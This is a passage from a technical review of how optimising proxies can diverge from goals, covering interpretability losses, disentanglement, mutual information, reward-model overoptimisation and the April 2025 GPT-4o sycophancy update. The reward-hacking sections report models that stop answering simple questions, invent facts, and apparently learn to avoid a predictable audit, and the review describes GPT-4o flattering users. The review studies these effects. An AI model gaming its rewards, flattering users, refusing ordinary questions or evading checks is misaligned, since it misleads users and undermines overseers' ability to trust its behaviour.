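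However, MonoScore depends heavily on the encoder used to compare images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) found that two images from the same dataset have an average similarity of 0.52 with CLIP but only 0.07 with DINOv3, so a latent that fired on images at random would get about those scores. The paper proposes a score that needs no outside encoder. It describes each image by the set of latents that fire on it, and measures how much these sets overlap among the images that activate a given latent. The correlation between this score and MonoScore ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 in SAEs for DINOv3, and from 0.22 to 0.90 in SAEs for CLIP.

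Filus and Pokuciński also compared MonoScore with the effect of deleting a latent. They trained a classifier on each SAE's latents to recognise 100 kinds of object, then deleted the latent that mattered most to one class. Classifiers trained on SAEs with a higher average MonoScore lost more accuracy on that class, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 across 18 SAEs for each image model. Sparsity may explain part of this, because a latent probably carries more of the information about an image when few others are active.

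### Training on MonoScore

The number of image pairs grows with the square of the number of images, which made the original calculation too slow for training. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found an exact shortcut. Let $\mathbf{h}_n$ be the encoder's vector for image $n$, scaled to length 1, and let $\mathbf{w} = \sum_n a_n\mathbf{h}_n$, $u = \sum_n a_n$ and $v = \sum_n a_n^2$. Then

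$$\text{MonoScore} = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 - v}{u^2 - v},$$

because squaring a sum produces every pair twice and every image paired with itself once. In the example, $u^2 - v$ is 5.29 − 1.89 = 3.4, twice the total weight in the table. For 65,536 images, the shortcut cut the calculation from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

MonoLoss is a training term equal to 1 minus the average MonoScore of the latents active in a batch. It was added to the usual loss of four types of SAE, each with 8,192 latents, trained on the activations of three image models. For a BatchTopK SAE on CLIP, MonoScore on new images rose from 0.361 to 0.514, and explained variance fell by less than one percentage point.

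The second measure was class purity. Each ImageNet photograph has one of 1,000 class labels, and a latent's purity is the share of the images it fires on that belong to the most common class among them. The table gives the average purity of the active latents without and with MonoLoss.

| SAE | CLIP | SigLIP2 | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.144 → 0.462 | 0.233 → 0.326 | 0.152 → 0.723 |
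| TopK | 0.159 → 0.251 | 0.340 → 0.416 | 0.128 → 0.431 |
| JumpReLU | 0.208 → 0.446 | 0.249 → 0.337 | 0.287 → 0.609 |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.002 → 0.007 | 0.037 → 0.077 | 0.002 → 0.004 |

Purity rose in all 12 combinations, though the gains in the last row are tiny. Each SAE was trained only once, but 12 increases out of 12 are unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement also seems to extend to weak activations, which the ratings in the SoLU study did not capture. For example, one latent fired strongly on polar bears and weakly on sports and food without MonoLoss, but fired mostly on bears at every strength with it.

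### What class purity can and cannot detect

MonoLoss uses no class labels, so training could have raised MonoScore by grouping images with similar backgrounds or colours, which would have left purity flat or lowered it. The increase in purity is therefore evidence that the new groupings are meaningful. But the two measures are related, since good image encoders tend to place images of the same class close together. The largest gains came from the supervised ViT, which was trained on labelled images. MonoLoss also generally harmed reconstruction most in this model.

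More seriously, making a latent fire on fewer images can improve both measures. Suppose the third image in the example shows a swimming polar bear instead of a hockey match, with a similarity of 0.7 to each of the other bears, and that all three activations are 1. The score is then (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3, or about 0.77. If the latent stops firing on the swimming bear, its score rises to 0.9, although it now misses a polar bear. Purity doesn't account for missed images either. A latent that fires on 10 of the 50 test images of a class and on nothing else has a purity of 1, the same as one that fires on all 50.

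A TopK SAE shows how much purity depends on this. It activates 64 latents on each of the 50,000 test images, so there are 3.2 million activations in all. Each class has only 50 images, so at most 8,192 × 50, or about 410,000, of these activations can come from the latents' most common classes. That is 13%, however the SAE is trained. If every latent fired equally often, average purity could not exceed 0.13. An average of 0.431 is possible only because many latents fire rarely while others fire very often on mixed images, and the average counts a rare latent as much as a common one. (Low purity isn't necessarily a fault. A latent for grass should fire on many classes.)

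Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues did not measure the share of relevant images on which each latent fires, which would have shown whether latents had become too narrow. The best evidence on coverage is indirect. Explained variance fell only slightly on CLIP and SigLIP2, which suggests that the BatchTopK SAEs as a whole still covered most of what they had before. However, stronger penalties left more latents with a score of zero, which happens when a latent fires on at most one image. With SigLIP2 and the strongest penalty, nearly 40% of latents scored zero.

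The loss may contribute to this because its average excludes latents that are inactive in a batch. If three latents score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, but it rises to 0.7 if the lowest-scoring one becomes inactive. The main SigLIP2 experiments used a much lower penalty weight, and on the supervised ViT few latents fell to zero even at high weights, so inactive latents can't explain the largest gains in purity.

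MonoLoss also scores each latent separately, so it doesn't discourage duplicate latents. The paper illustrates 14 BatchTopK latents trained with MonoLoss, of which two respond to cats and two to jellyfish. These examples are too few to show that duplication increased, but it would be worth checking.

### Fine-tuning image classifiers

The side effects were clearer when Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with MonoLoss, so that the loss could change the network itself. At first the network overfitted to a fixed subset of the images, which kept its MonoScore high. To prevent this, they added a linear layer before the classifier's output and applied MonoLoss to that layer instead.

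They then ranked the units of each network by MonoScore and compared units of equal rank. In a network fine-tuned without MonoLoss on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, one unit fired on 2,837 images, including frogs, ships and aeroplanes. The unit of the same rank in the network with MonoLoss fired on only 73, and the examples shown were all horses. The paper presents this as a sign of selectivity. But CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images of horses, so the unit fires on at most about 7% of the horses in either set, and someone who labelled it "horses" would wrongly expect it to fire on the rest.

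In another comparison, the unit with the same index in both networks fired on 6,181 images without MonoLoss and 51 with it, but its MonoScore was only slightly higher with MonoLoss (0.848 against 0.795). The unit trained without MonoLoss responded to frogs, dogs, deer and cars. It probably scored so well because the experiments used CLIP to measure similarity, and CLIP rates even unrelated images as fairly similar.

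MonoLoss did not make the classifiers worse at their task. The largest reported gain in accuracy was 0.6 percentage points, on ImageNet with the highest of four penalty weights. With the other three weights, accuracy was very slightly below the baseline, so the gain may be noise.

### Sparse autoencoders trained with labelled concepts

Instead of inferring meaning from similarity, researchers can tell an SAE which concept a latent should represent. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, did this for language models, and proposed a Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) to test the result. Given texts with and without a concept, the score combines three quantities:

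- $c$ is the accuracy with which the best single latent detects the concept.
- $l = 2(c - c')$, where $c'$ is the accuracy of the best remaining latent after the first has been removed. It is high if no other latent can do the same job.
- $g$ is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from using additional latents along with the best one.

The score is $c\,(l+g)/2$, averaged over concepts. For usernames, an ordinary SAE had $c = 0.69$, $l = 0.04$ and $g = 0.71$, which gives 0.26. A guided SAE had $c = 0.93$, $l = 0.53$ and $g = 0.94$, which gives 0.68. Low scores are slightly misleading. If no latent carries any information about a concept, accuracy stays at 0.5 whichever latents one adds or removes, so $l = 0$, $g = 1$ and the score is 0.25 rather than 0.

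A guided SAE reserves one latent for each labelled concept. Its loss combines the reconstruction error with a cross-entropy term that pushes the reserved latent towards 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Härle and colleagues trained such SAEs on Llama 3 8B for toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 types of private information. The average FMS was 0.52, compared with 0.27 for SAEs trained on the same texts without the extra term. Each reserved latent was the best single detector of its concept, for all 26 concepts. The reserved latents had an average accuracy of 86%, which the ordinary SAEs matched only by combining an average of 41 latents.

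The labels trained the latent to achieve high accuracy, so high accuracy is little evidence about Goodhart's law. The value of $l$ is more informative, because nothing in the loss stops other latents from carrying the same concept. The results for $l$ were mixed. For toxicity, removing the reserved latent reduced accuracy only from 78% to 71%, giving an $l$ of 0.14. The next-best latent fired on swear words. A public SAE trained on 8.5 billion tokens without any concept labels also had a higher FMS for toxicity than the guided SAE (0.42 versus 0.37), though it did much worse on Shakespeare and private information.

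Adding guidance to that public SAE afterwards raised its FMS on all three datasets but lowered its score on SAEBench's measure of how well the language model works with the SAE inserted. That score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.991 to about 0.977 for toxicity and Shakespeare. For private information, it fell to 0.897 in the run with the highest FMS and to 0.950 with less training.

Steering is a better second measure than FMS because the SAE's training never involved generated text. Härle and colleagues added or subtracted the reserved latent's direction in the model's activations during text generation. Their success rate is the average of a score for the desired change and a language model's rating of grammar and coherence.

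| Method | Less toxicity | Shakespearean style | Less private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Difference of activations | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Guided SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

This test could have failed, since a latent that detects a concept doesn't necessarily influence what the model writes. The scores for toxicity and private information came from existing external tools, so the guided SAE can't have learned those tools' particular errors from its labels. The Shakespeare score is less independent, because its classifier was trained on the same dataset.

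Guidance improves only concepts that have labels, and each SAE had 24,576 latents. Coarse labels can also limit how specific a latent's meaning is. When only whole passages were labelled, every token in a toxic passage counted as toxic, so the reserved latent detected toxic passages rather than toxic words and fired throughout them, including on harmless words.

### Searching for the explanation with the best score

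An older paper, *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022), examines why researchers should not simply optimise their evaluation metrics. It covers explanations that rank the words of a sentence by how much each contributed to a classifier's decision. Two common metrics test these rankings by changing the sentence. Comprehensiveness removes words in order, starting with the most important, and averages the resulting falls in the classifier's predicted probability. Sufficiency starts with an empty sentence, adds the words back in the same order, and averages the remaining gap to the original prediction, so a lower score is better.

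Researchers usually devise an explanation method for other reasons and then report its score. Zhou and Shah instead searched for the ranking with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their search builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. They tested it on a classifier of film reviews and compared it with standard methods, including LIME and SHAP, on the target and four other metrics:

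| Method | Target (higher is better) | Removing top word changes decision (higher) | Share of words removed before decision changes (lower) | Deletion correlation (higher) | Insertion correlation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| Search | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
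| Random ranking | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Occlusion, which removes each word separately and measures the effect, scores best in two columns by construction. A random ranking scores best in the last column, so that column is not a useful test. In the remaining columns, the search is competitive, and it needs the fewest deletions to change the model's decision.

Zhou and Shah considered the objection from Goodhart's law and concluded that their findings "largely dispel every concern". Besides using other metrics, they added random noise to the rankings to test whether the search had exploited quirks of the classifier. A ranking that relied on such quirks should lose its advantage quickly. On two metrics, the rankings found by the search degraded slightly faster than the others but remained the best even with the most noise.

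The other metrics are weak evidence of independence, since all of them also delete or insert words and observe the classifier. The third column even uses the same sequence of deletions as comprehensiveness. A further experiment was more demanding. Zhou and Shah gave the reviews random labels, planted text that revealed the label, and retrained the classifier, so they knew which words it had to rely on. They then measured the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top:

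| Planted text | Search | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, in all reviews | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| A sentence, in positive reviews only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| A sentence, in all reviews | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Replaced words, in all reviews | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Replaced words, in positive reviews only | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The search was clearly best only where the test closely resembled its target metric. The two were similar because deleting the planted sentence from a positive review left it without one, like the negative reviews. Elsewhere, the search was about as good as the established methods. Optimising the metric did no obvious harm, but much of the search's lead disappeared.

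The pruning searches in weight-sparse transformers, which found a neat circuit even for a nonsense task, turned out worse. One plausible reason is that they had far more candidates to choose from. The 19 words of an average review can be ranked in about $10^{17}$ ways, while there are about $10^{301}$ ways to choose which of just 1,000 nodes to keep.

### What makes a second measure independent

An improvement in a second measure is convincing only if the errors in the first measure don't also improve the second. Suppose training raises a proxy by 1 unit, of which a share $g$ is a real improvement in the goal and $1-g$ is error. If a fraction $r$ of that error carries over to the second measure, and the second measure registers real improvement in full, it rises by

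$$g + r(1-g).$$

A rise of 0.5 could mean that half of the improvement was real and no error carried over ($g = 0.5$, $r = 0$), or that none of it was real and half of the error carried over ($g = 0$, $r = 0.5$). The second measure therefore has to respond differently to any shortcut that training is likely to find, and using a different formula doesn't guarantee this.

By this standard, purity is a good check on whether MonoLoss groups unrelated images, but not on whether it makes latents too narrow. A better check for narrowness would be the share of a class's images on which a latent fires, because that share falls as the latent narrows. Zhou and Shah point out that planted words are a strong test because the evaluation uses information that the explanation method cannot access, much as a classifier is tested on labels it has not seen. Steering has a similar advantage as a test of guided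 SAEs.

These proxies are also closer to interpretability than decorrelation is. A rotation can mix polar bears and hockey in every neuron without changing the decorrelation penalty, but MonoScore would fall sharply. Proxies based on labels likewise depend on what a latent means, and those based on word deletions depend on what a classifier uses. The remaining shortcuts, such as firing on only some polar bears, tend to make a description incomplete rather than mix unrelated concepts.

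In the more successful cases, optimisation also changed only the SAE or the ranking, while the model under study stayed fixed. When MonoLoss could change the network, it initially caused overfitting. Keeping the model fixed is not sufficient for success, though, since the orthogonality penalties on SAEs also kept it fixed and left auto-interpretability scores almost unchanged.

The user study by Pach and colleagues suggests a more direct test of MonoLoss. Raters could describe latents trained with and without it, then predict whether each latent fires on new images, including some that fit the description but don't activate the latent. Raters would predict poorly for a latent that fires on 7% of horses, however similar those horses look.

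## The same mismatch in other training objectives

Interpretability researchers can rarely measure their goal, so they can't track it while they optimise a proxy. Several other areas of machine learning also train on proxies, but their goals are easier to measure, at least in experiments. Results from these areas show more ways that a proxy can improve without the goal improving, and how far optimisation can go before this happens.

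### Disentangled representations

Training for monosemantic neurons most closely resembles older work on learning disentangled representations of images. For images of simple shapes that vary in size and position, a disentangled network would store size, horizontal position and vertical position in separate coordinates. Researchers often generate such images themselves, so they know the true factors and can check whether the network has separated them.

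Most of the methods train a variational autoencoder. For each image, its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate. The network then samples each coordinate from the normal distribution with that mean and variance, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the samples. To encourage disentanglement, the methods add a penalty that pushes the sampled coordinates towards statistical independence. After training, however, people use the means as the representation rather than the samples.

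Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained over 12,000 models to test this approach. They combined six methods, six penalty strengths and seven data sets, with 50 random seeds for each combination. One of their measures was total correlation, which is zero when the coordinates are independent. As the penalty got stronger, the total correlation of the sampled code generally fell, as intended, but that of the mean code generally rose. The one exception was a method that penalises correlation between the means directly.

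The random noise makes this possible. It adds variance to each coordinate but no covariance between coordinates. If a share $v$ of each coordinate's variance comes from its mean and the rest from noise, then

$$\rho_{\text{sampled}} = v\,\rho_{\text{mean}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two coordinates. Suppose that with a weak penalty $v = 0.9$ and the means have a correlation of 0.3, so the sampled correlation is 0.27. With a strong penalty, $v$ might fall to 0.2 while the correlation between the means rises to 0.8. The sampled correlation is then only 0.16, so the penalty has improved although the code that people use is far more correlated. The SoLU networks had a similar problem, because the raters looked at activations before the LayerNorm and the rest of the network used the activations after it.

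A more correlated mean code is not necessarily less disentangled, though. Locatello and colleagues compared several scores that need no labels, including total correlation and reconstruction error, with six measures of disentanglement that use the true factors. None of the label-free scores reliably identified the well-disentangled models, and calculating total correlation from the means instead of the sampled code made little difference. Correcting the mismatch between the two codes would therefore not have made total correlation a good proxy for disentanglement.

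They also prove that independence alone can't identify the true factors. Any set of independent factors with continuous distributions can be remixed in infinitely many ways so that each new coordinate depends on every factor, while the new coordinates are still independent and have the same distributions as before. One way is to stretch each factor until its distribution is normal, rotate the result, and then undo the stretching. A decoder can compensate for the remixing, so the original code and the remixed code can generate exactly the same images. A method that uses only the images therefore can't determine which code is the right one.

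This is a stronger version of the rotation argument against decorrelation. Independent component analysis can often find the right rotation if the mixing is linear, but not once a network can also stretch the coordinates nonlinearly. The theorem does not rule out success in practice, because architectures and real data may favour the pure code, but independence alone would not explain that success.

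The experiments also show that a single training run can be misleading. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a lucky seed and a badly chosen penalty strength often scored higher than a run with an unlucky seed and a well-chosen one. The TinyStories experiment compared single runs, so some of the differences between them could also be due to the seed.

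Good settings also transferred poorly to new data sets and measures. Locatello and colleagues picked the best settings on one data set by one measure, then compared a new run using those settings with a randomly chosen model. The new run did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the data set and measure stayed the same, but in only 54.9% when both changed. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that what counts as disentangled sometimes depends on the measure.

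Finally, they tested whether a classifier needs fewer labelled examples to learn from a disentangled code, a supposed benefit of disentanglement, and found no reliable gain. They did not test whether people understand such codes better, and they name interpretability as one of the benefits that future work should try to demonstrate.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much observing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Around 2018, several successful methods for learning image representations were said to work by maximising it. They took two views of the same image, such as two patches, and trained encoders to produce codes that shared as much information as possible.

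In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation on handwritten digits, using the top and bottom halves of each image as the two views. They wanted to encode the top half so that a linear classifier could recognise the digit from the code. The same classifier reaches about 85% accuracy on the raw pixels, and ordinary networks trained with labels reach about 94%.

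They began with invertible encoders, which allow the original image to be recovered exactly from its code. Such an encoder loses no information, so

$$I\big(g_1(X_1);\,g_2(X_2)\big) = I(X_1;\,X_2)$$

for any invertible encoders $g_1$ and $g_2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two halves and $I$ is their mutual information. The right side is the most that any pair of encoders can achieve. Every invertible encoder is therefore already optimal, and training has nothing left to improve. But when Tschannen and colleagues trained invertible encoders with the usual estimates of mutual information, accuracy improved. The true mutual information stayed constant throughout, so it can't explain the improvement.

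They also trained an invertible encoder to make classification difficult. Classification was less accurate from the encoder's output than from raw pixels, although the mutual information was still at its maximum. Similarly, a compressed image file contains everything in the picture, but in a form that a linear classifier can hardly use.

The benefit had to come from the way the methods estimate mutual information. True mutual information is very hard to calculate, so they maximise a lower bound on it. The bound uses a critic, a function that scores how well a top half and a bottom half match. More flexible critics can give bounds closer to the true value. With one of the two common estimators, the most flexible critic gave the highest estimate, but the resulting codes barely beat raw pixels. The simplest critic gave the lowest estimate and the most useful codes.

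Tschannen and colleagues suggest that the methods work because of how they arrange the codes in space. A simple critic essentially measures how closely two codes point in the same direction. To score well with it, an encoder has to put matching halves close together and others further apart, which also helps a linear classifier. A flexible critic could recognise matching halves even if their codes were badly tangled, so training would put less pressure on the encoder to arrange them neatly. The type of encoder also mattered, since convolutional networks gave clearly better codes than MLPs trained to the same estimate, although both types did equally well when trained with labels.

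In this case, a researcher who trusted the official explanation would have tried to estimate mutual information more accurately, which would have made the codes worse. An interpretability penalty could likewise help for reasons unrelated to the property it measures. For example, if Yan and colleagues' decorrelation penalty worked by reducing overfitting, measuring correlation more exactly would not necessarily have helped more.

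### Reward models

The most detailed measurements of a proxy under optimisation come from reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to avoid the cost of collecting their judgements. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

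They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They used the KL divergence to measure how far each method had moved the model's behaviour. It is zero if every answer keeps its original probability and grows as the probabilities change. For best-of-$n$ it is at most about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

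With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each setting. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, best-of-$n$ reaches its peak at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The gold score would return to its starting value only at $d = 5$, or about 200 billion answers. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-$n$ from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

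Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not make the gold score fall. The paper attributes most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Larger language models did not overoptimise the proxy more than smaller ones, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early, and did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence.

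The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, as one of the paper's examples shows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a tornado, which the gold model rated much lower. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly higher than the sponge. The curves therefore measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model and people.

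The same formula fits results from methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ did about as well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact shape of the curve.

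### How far to optimise

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. In their idealised model, answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards. The greatest possible improvement is then roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \ln M\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $M$ is the number of comparisons. The square root appears because the best of $N$ normal random numbers is typically about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons contain information about at most $2M$ answers. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, the data can't support further improvement, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

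They tested how the gold reward depends on the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The highest gold reward followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted about as well, but $M$ and $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse. In the idealised formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the greatest possible improvement by only about 40%, so collecting more data is a slow way to make a proxy safer to optimise.

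Collecting fresh data during training helps more, but each extra round adds less. If a researcher divides the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the reinforcement-learning formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts a gain of $\beta d \ln k$, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows overoptimisation, with diminishing gains. It also reports that reward models that reason before giving a score did better than simpler ones on validation tests, but often did worse when researchers optimised a language model against them. As with mutual information, the more accurate measure was not always the better training objective.

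### Rubrics and stronger graders

Much recent training replaces the reward model with a language model that checks each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria for each question. Rubrics are more readable than a single learned score, but the gold score can still rise and then fall. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weaker grader, and regularly had a stronger grader mark the model's answers to a separate benchmark. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined to about 28%, while the weaker grader's score rose to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. If the weaker grader had only been too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have kept moving together.

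To remedy this, they leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion is always worth satisfying. On the scientific questions, this reduced the fall to 18.0 and 16.4 points respectively. The peak scores barely changed, so the method slows the damage without preventing it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two possible causes of such a fall. The grader may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained one model with a weak grader and another with a strong one, and checked both with three leading models from different companies. With the weak grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. On a separate medical benchmark, this model peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter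 of its gain, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving until the end.

But the same three checkers preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original on 85.8% of medical questions when they had the rubric, and preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimising a proxy worsens whatever the proxy leaves out.

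The medical benchmark also used rubrics and did not show this decline. A second measure can share the proxy's main fault even if it uses different questions and a better grader. The equivalent mistake in interpretability would be to check an auto-interpretability score with a stronger language model but keep the same easy comparison text.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a milder outcome when they trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a KL penalty. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, but gold reward levelled off, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. These results are compatible with the earlier curves if the penalty stopped the models near the peak, as expected given that it acts like early stopping.

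Behaviour changed greatly even though the average stayed flat. One of the two reward models gave higher scores to answers that sounded diligent. Models trained against it stopped answering many simple factual questions, and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. The share of unanswered questions rose from 10% to 67% in one model and from 21% to 98% in another. The other reward model gave higher scores to confident details. Models trained against it invented facts about non-existent books, towns and studies in 97% to 100% of tests, although they had already done so in 83% and 95% before this training.

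Wang and colleagues also tried occasional audits, in which the gold reward replaces the proxy for a random sample of answers and the model loses reward for exploiting the difference between the two. Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. When they audited only answers that a fixed rule flagged as suspicious, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the rule's threshold. They interpret this as a first sign that models learn to avoid a predictable check. A second measure added to training can therefore become a target too.

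### The geometry of rising and falling reward

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why the true reward may rise and then fall even when the proxy is fixed and contains no random noise. They study small environments in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and receives a reward for each action. They describe each policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often the agent takes each action in each state, counting later actions less. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat sides.

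Total reward is a linear function on this solid, so the true reward and the proxy each correspond to a direction, with an angle $\theta$ between them. If $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction raises both rewards at first. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the solid and can't go further in that direction. Optimisation then continues along the side in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

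Suppose that, on a map, the proxy increases fastest to the east and the true reward increases fastest 60 degrees north of east. Each kilometre east raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by cos 60° = 0.5. Then a fence running from north-west to south-east blocks the way. Following it south-east still raises the proxy by cos 45° = 0.71 per kilometre, but changes the true reward by cos 105° = −0.26.

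The proxy rises more slowly along the fence, which gives a warning that doesn't depend on measuring the true reward. If the path turns away from the proxy's direction by an angle $\varphi$, the proxy's rate of increase falls to $\cos\varphi$. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the opposite side of the proxy, at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ to the path, and it falls if this exceeds 90 degrees. That happens exactly when

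$$\cos\varphi < \sin\theta.$$

Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training when the proxy's rate of increase drops below a fraction $\sin\theta$ of its greatest possible rate. In the example, the fraction at the fence is 0.71, which is less than sin 60° = 0.87, so training stops there.

The rule is cautious because it has to allow for every true reward within the angle $\theta$. If the true reward had increased fastest 60 degrees south of east, following the fence would have raised it by cos 15° = 0.97 per kilometre, and stopping would have missed that gain.

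The experiments tested these ideas on grids, random environments and branching trees, using proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. That percentage depends on how the proxies were generated, so it isn't an estimate for any real system. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

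The rule also needs an upper limit on $\theta$, and its guarantee fails if that limit is too low. With a reward model, one could estimate the angle by asking experts to judge some of the behaviour. For an interpretability penalty, nobody knows the angle between, for example, decorrelation and human understanding, and the two may not even be linear functions on the same space. But the geometry suggests that when a penalty falls quickly at first and then slowly, the easy improvements may be over, and the second measure needs closer attention from then on.

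### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar failure in ChatGPT, a widely used product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version of the model the next day.

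OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the update. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

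The findings of Wang and colleagues suggest why the ratings could matter so much. Their two reward models scored sycophantic answers about the same as other answers, and sycophancy did not increase during training. Models learned the behaviour that a reward model scored higher, while a fault that it neither rewarded nor penalised stayed roughly as common as before. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, adding those ratings could make training reward sycophancy.

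OpenAI had several checks before release, and most of them were positive:

- Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour and abilities generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy.

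OpenAI released the update because users responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor second measure because it relied on thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, and the training had just begun to reward such ratings. Agreeable answers would tend to improve both the test results and the training reward. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer, but much less dependent on the training signal.

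OpenAI's account is an early assessment and includes no measurements of the effect of each change, so the ratings may have contributed less than the company implies. OpenAI has since said it will include sycophancy tests in its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

### How the goal changes as optimisation continues

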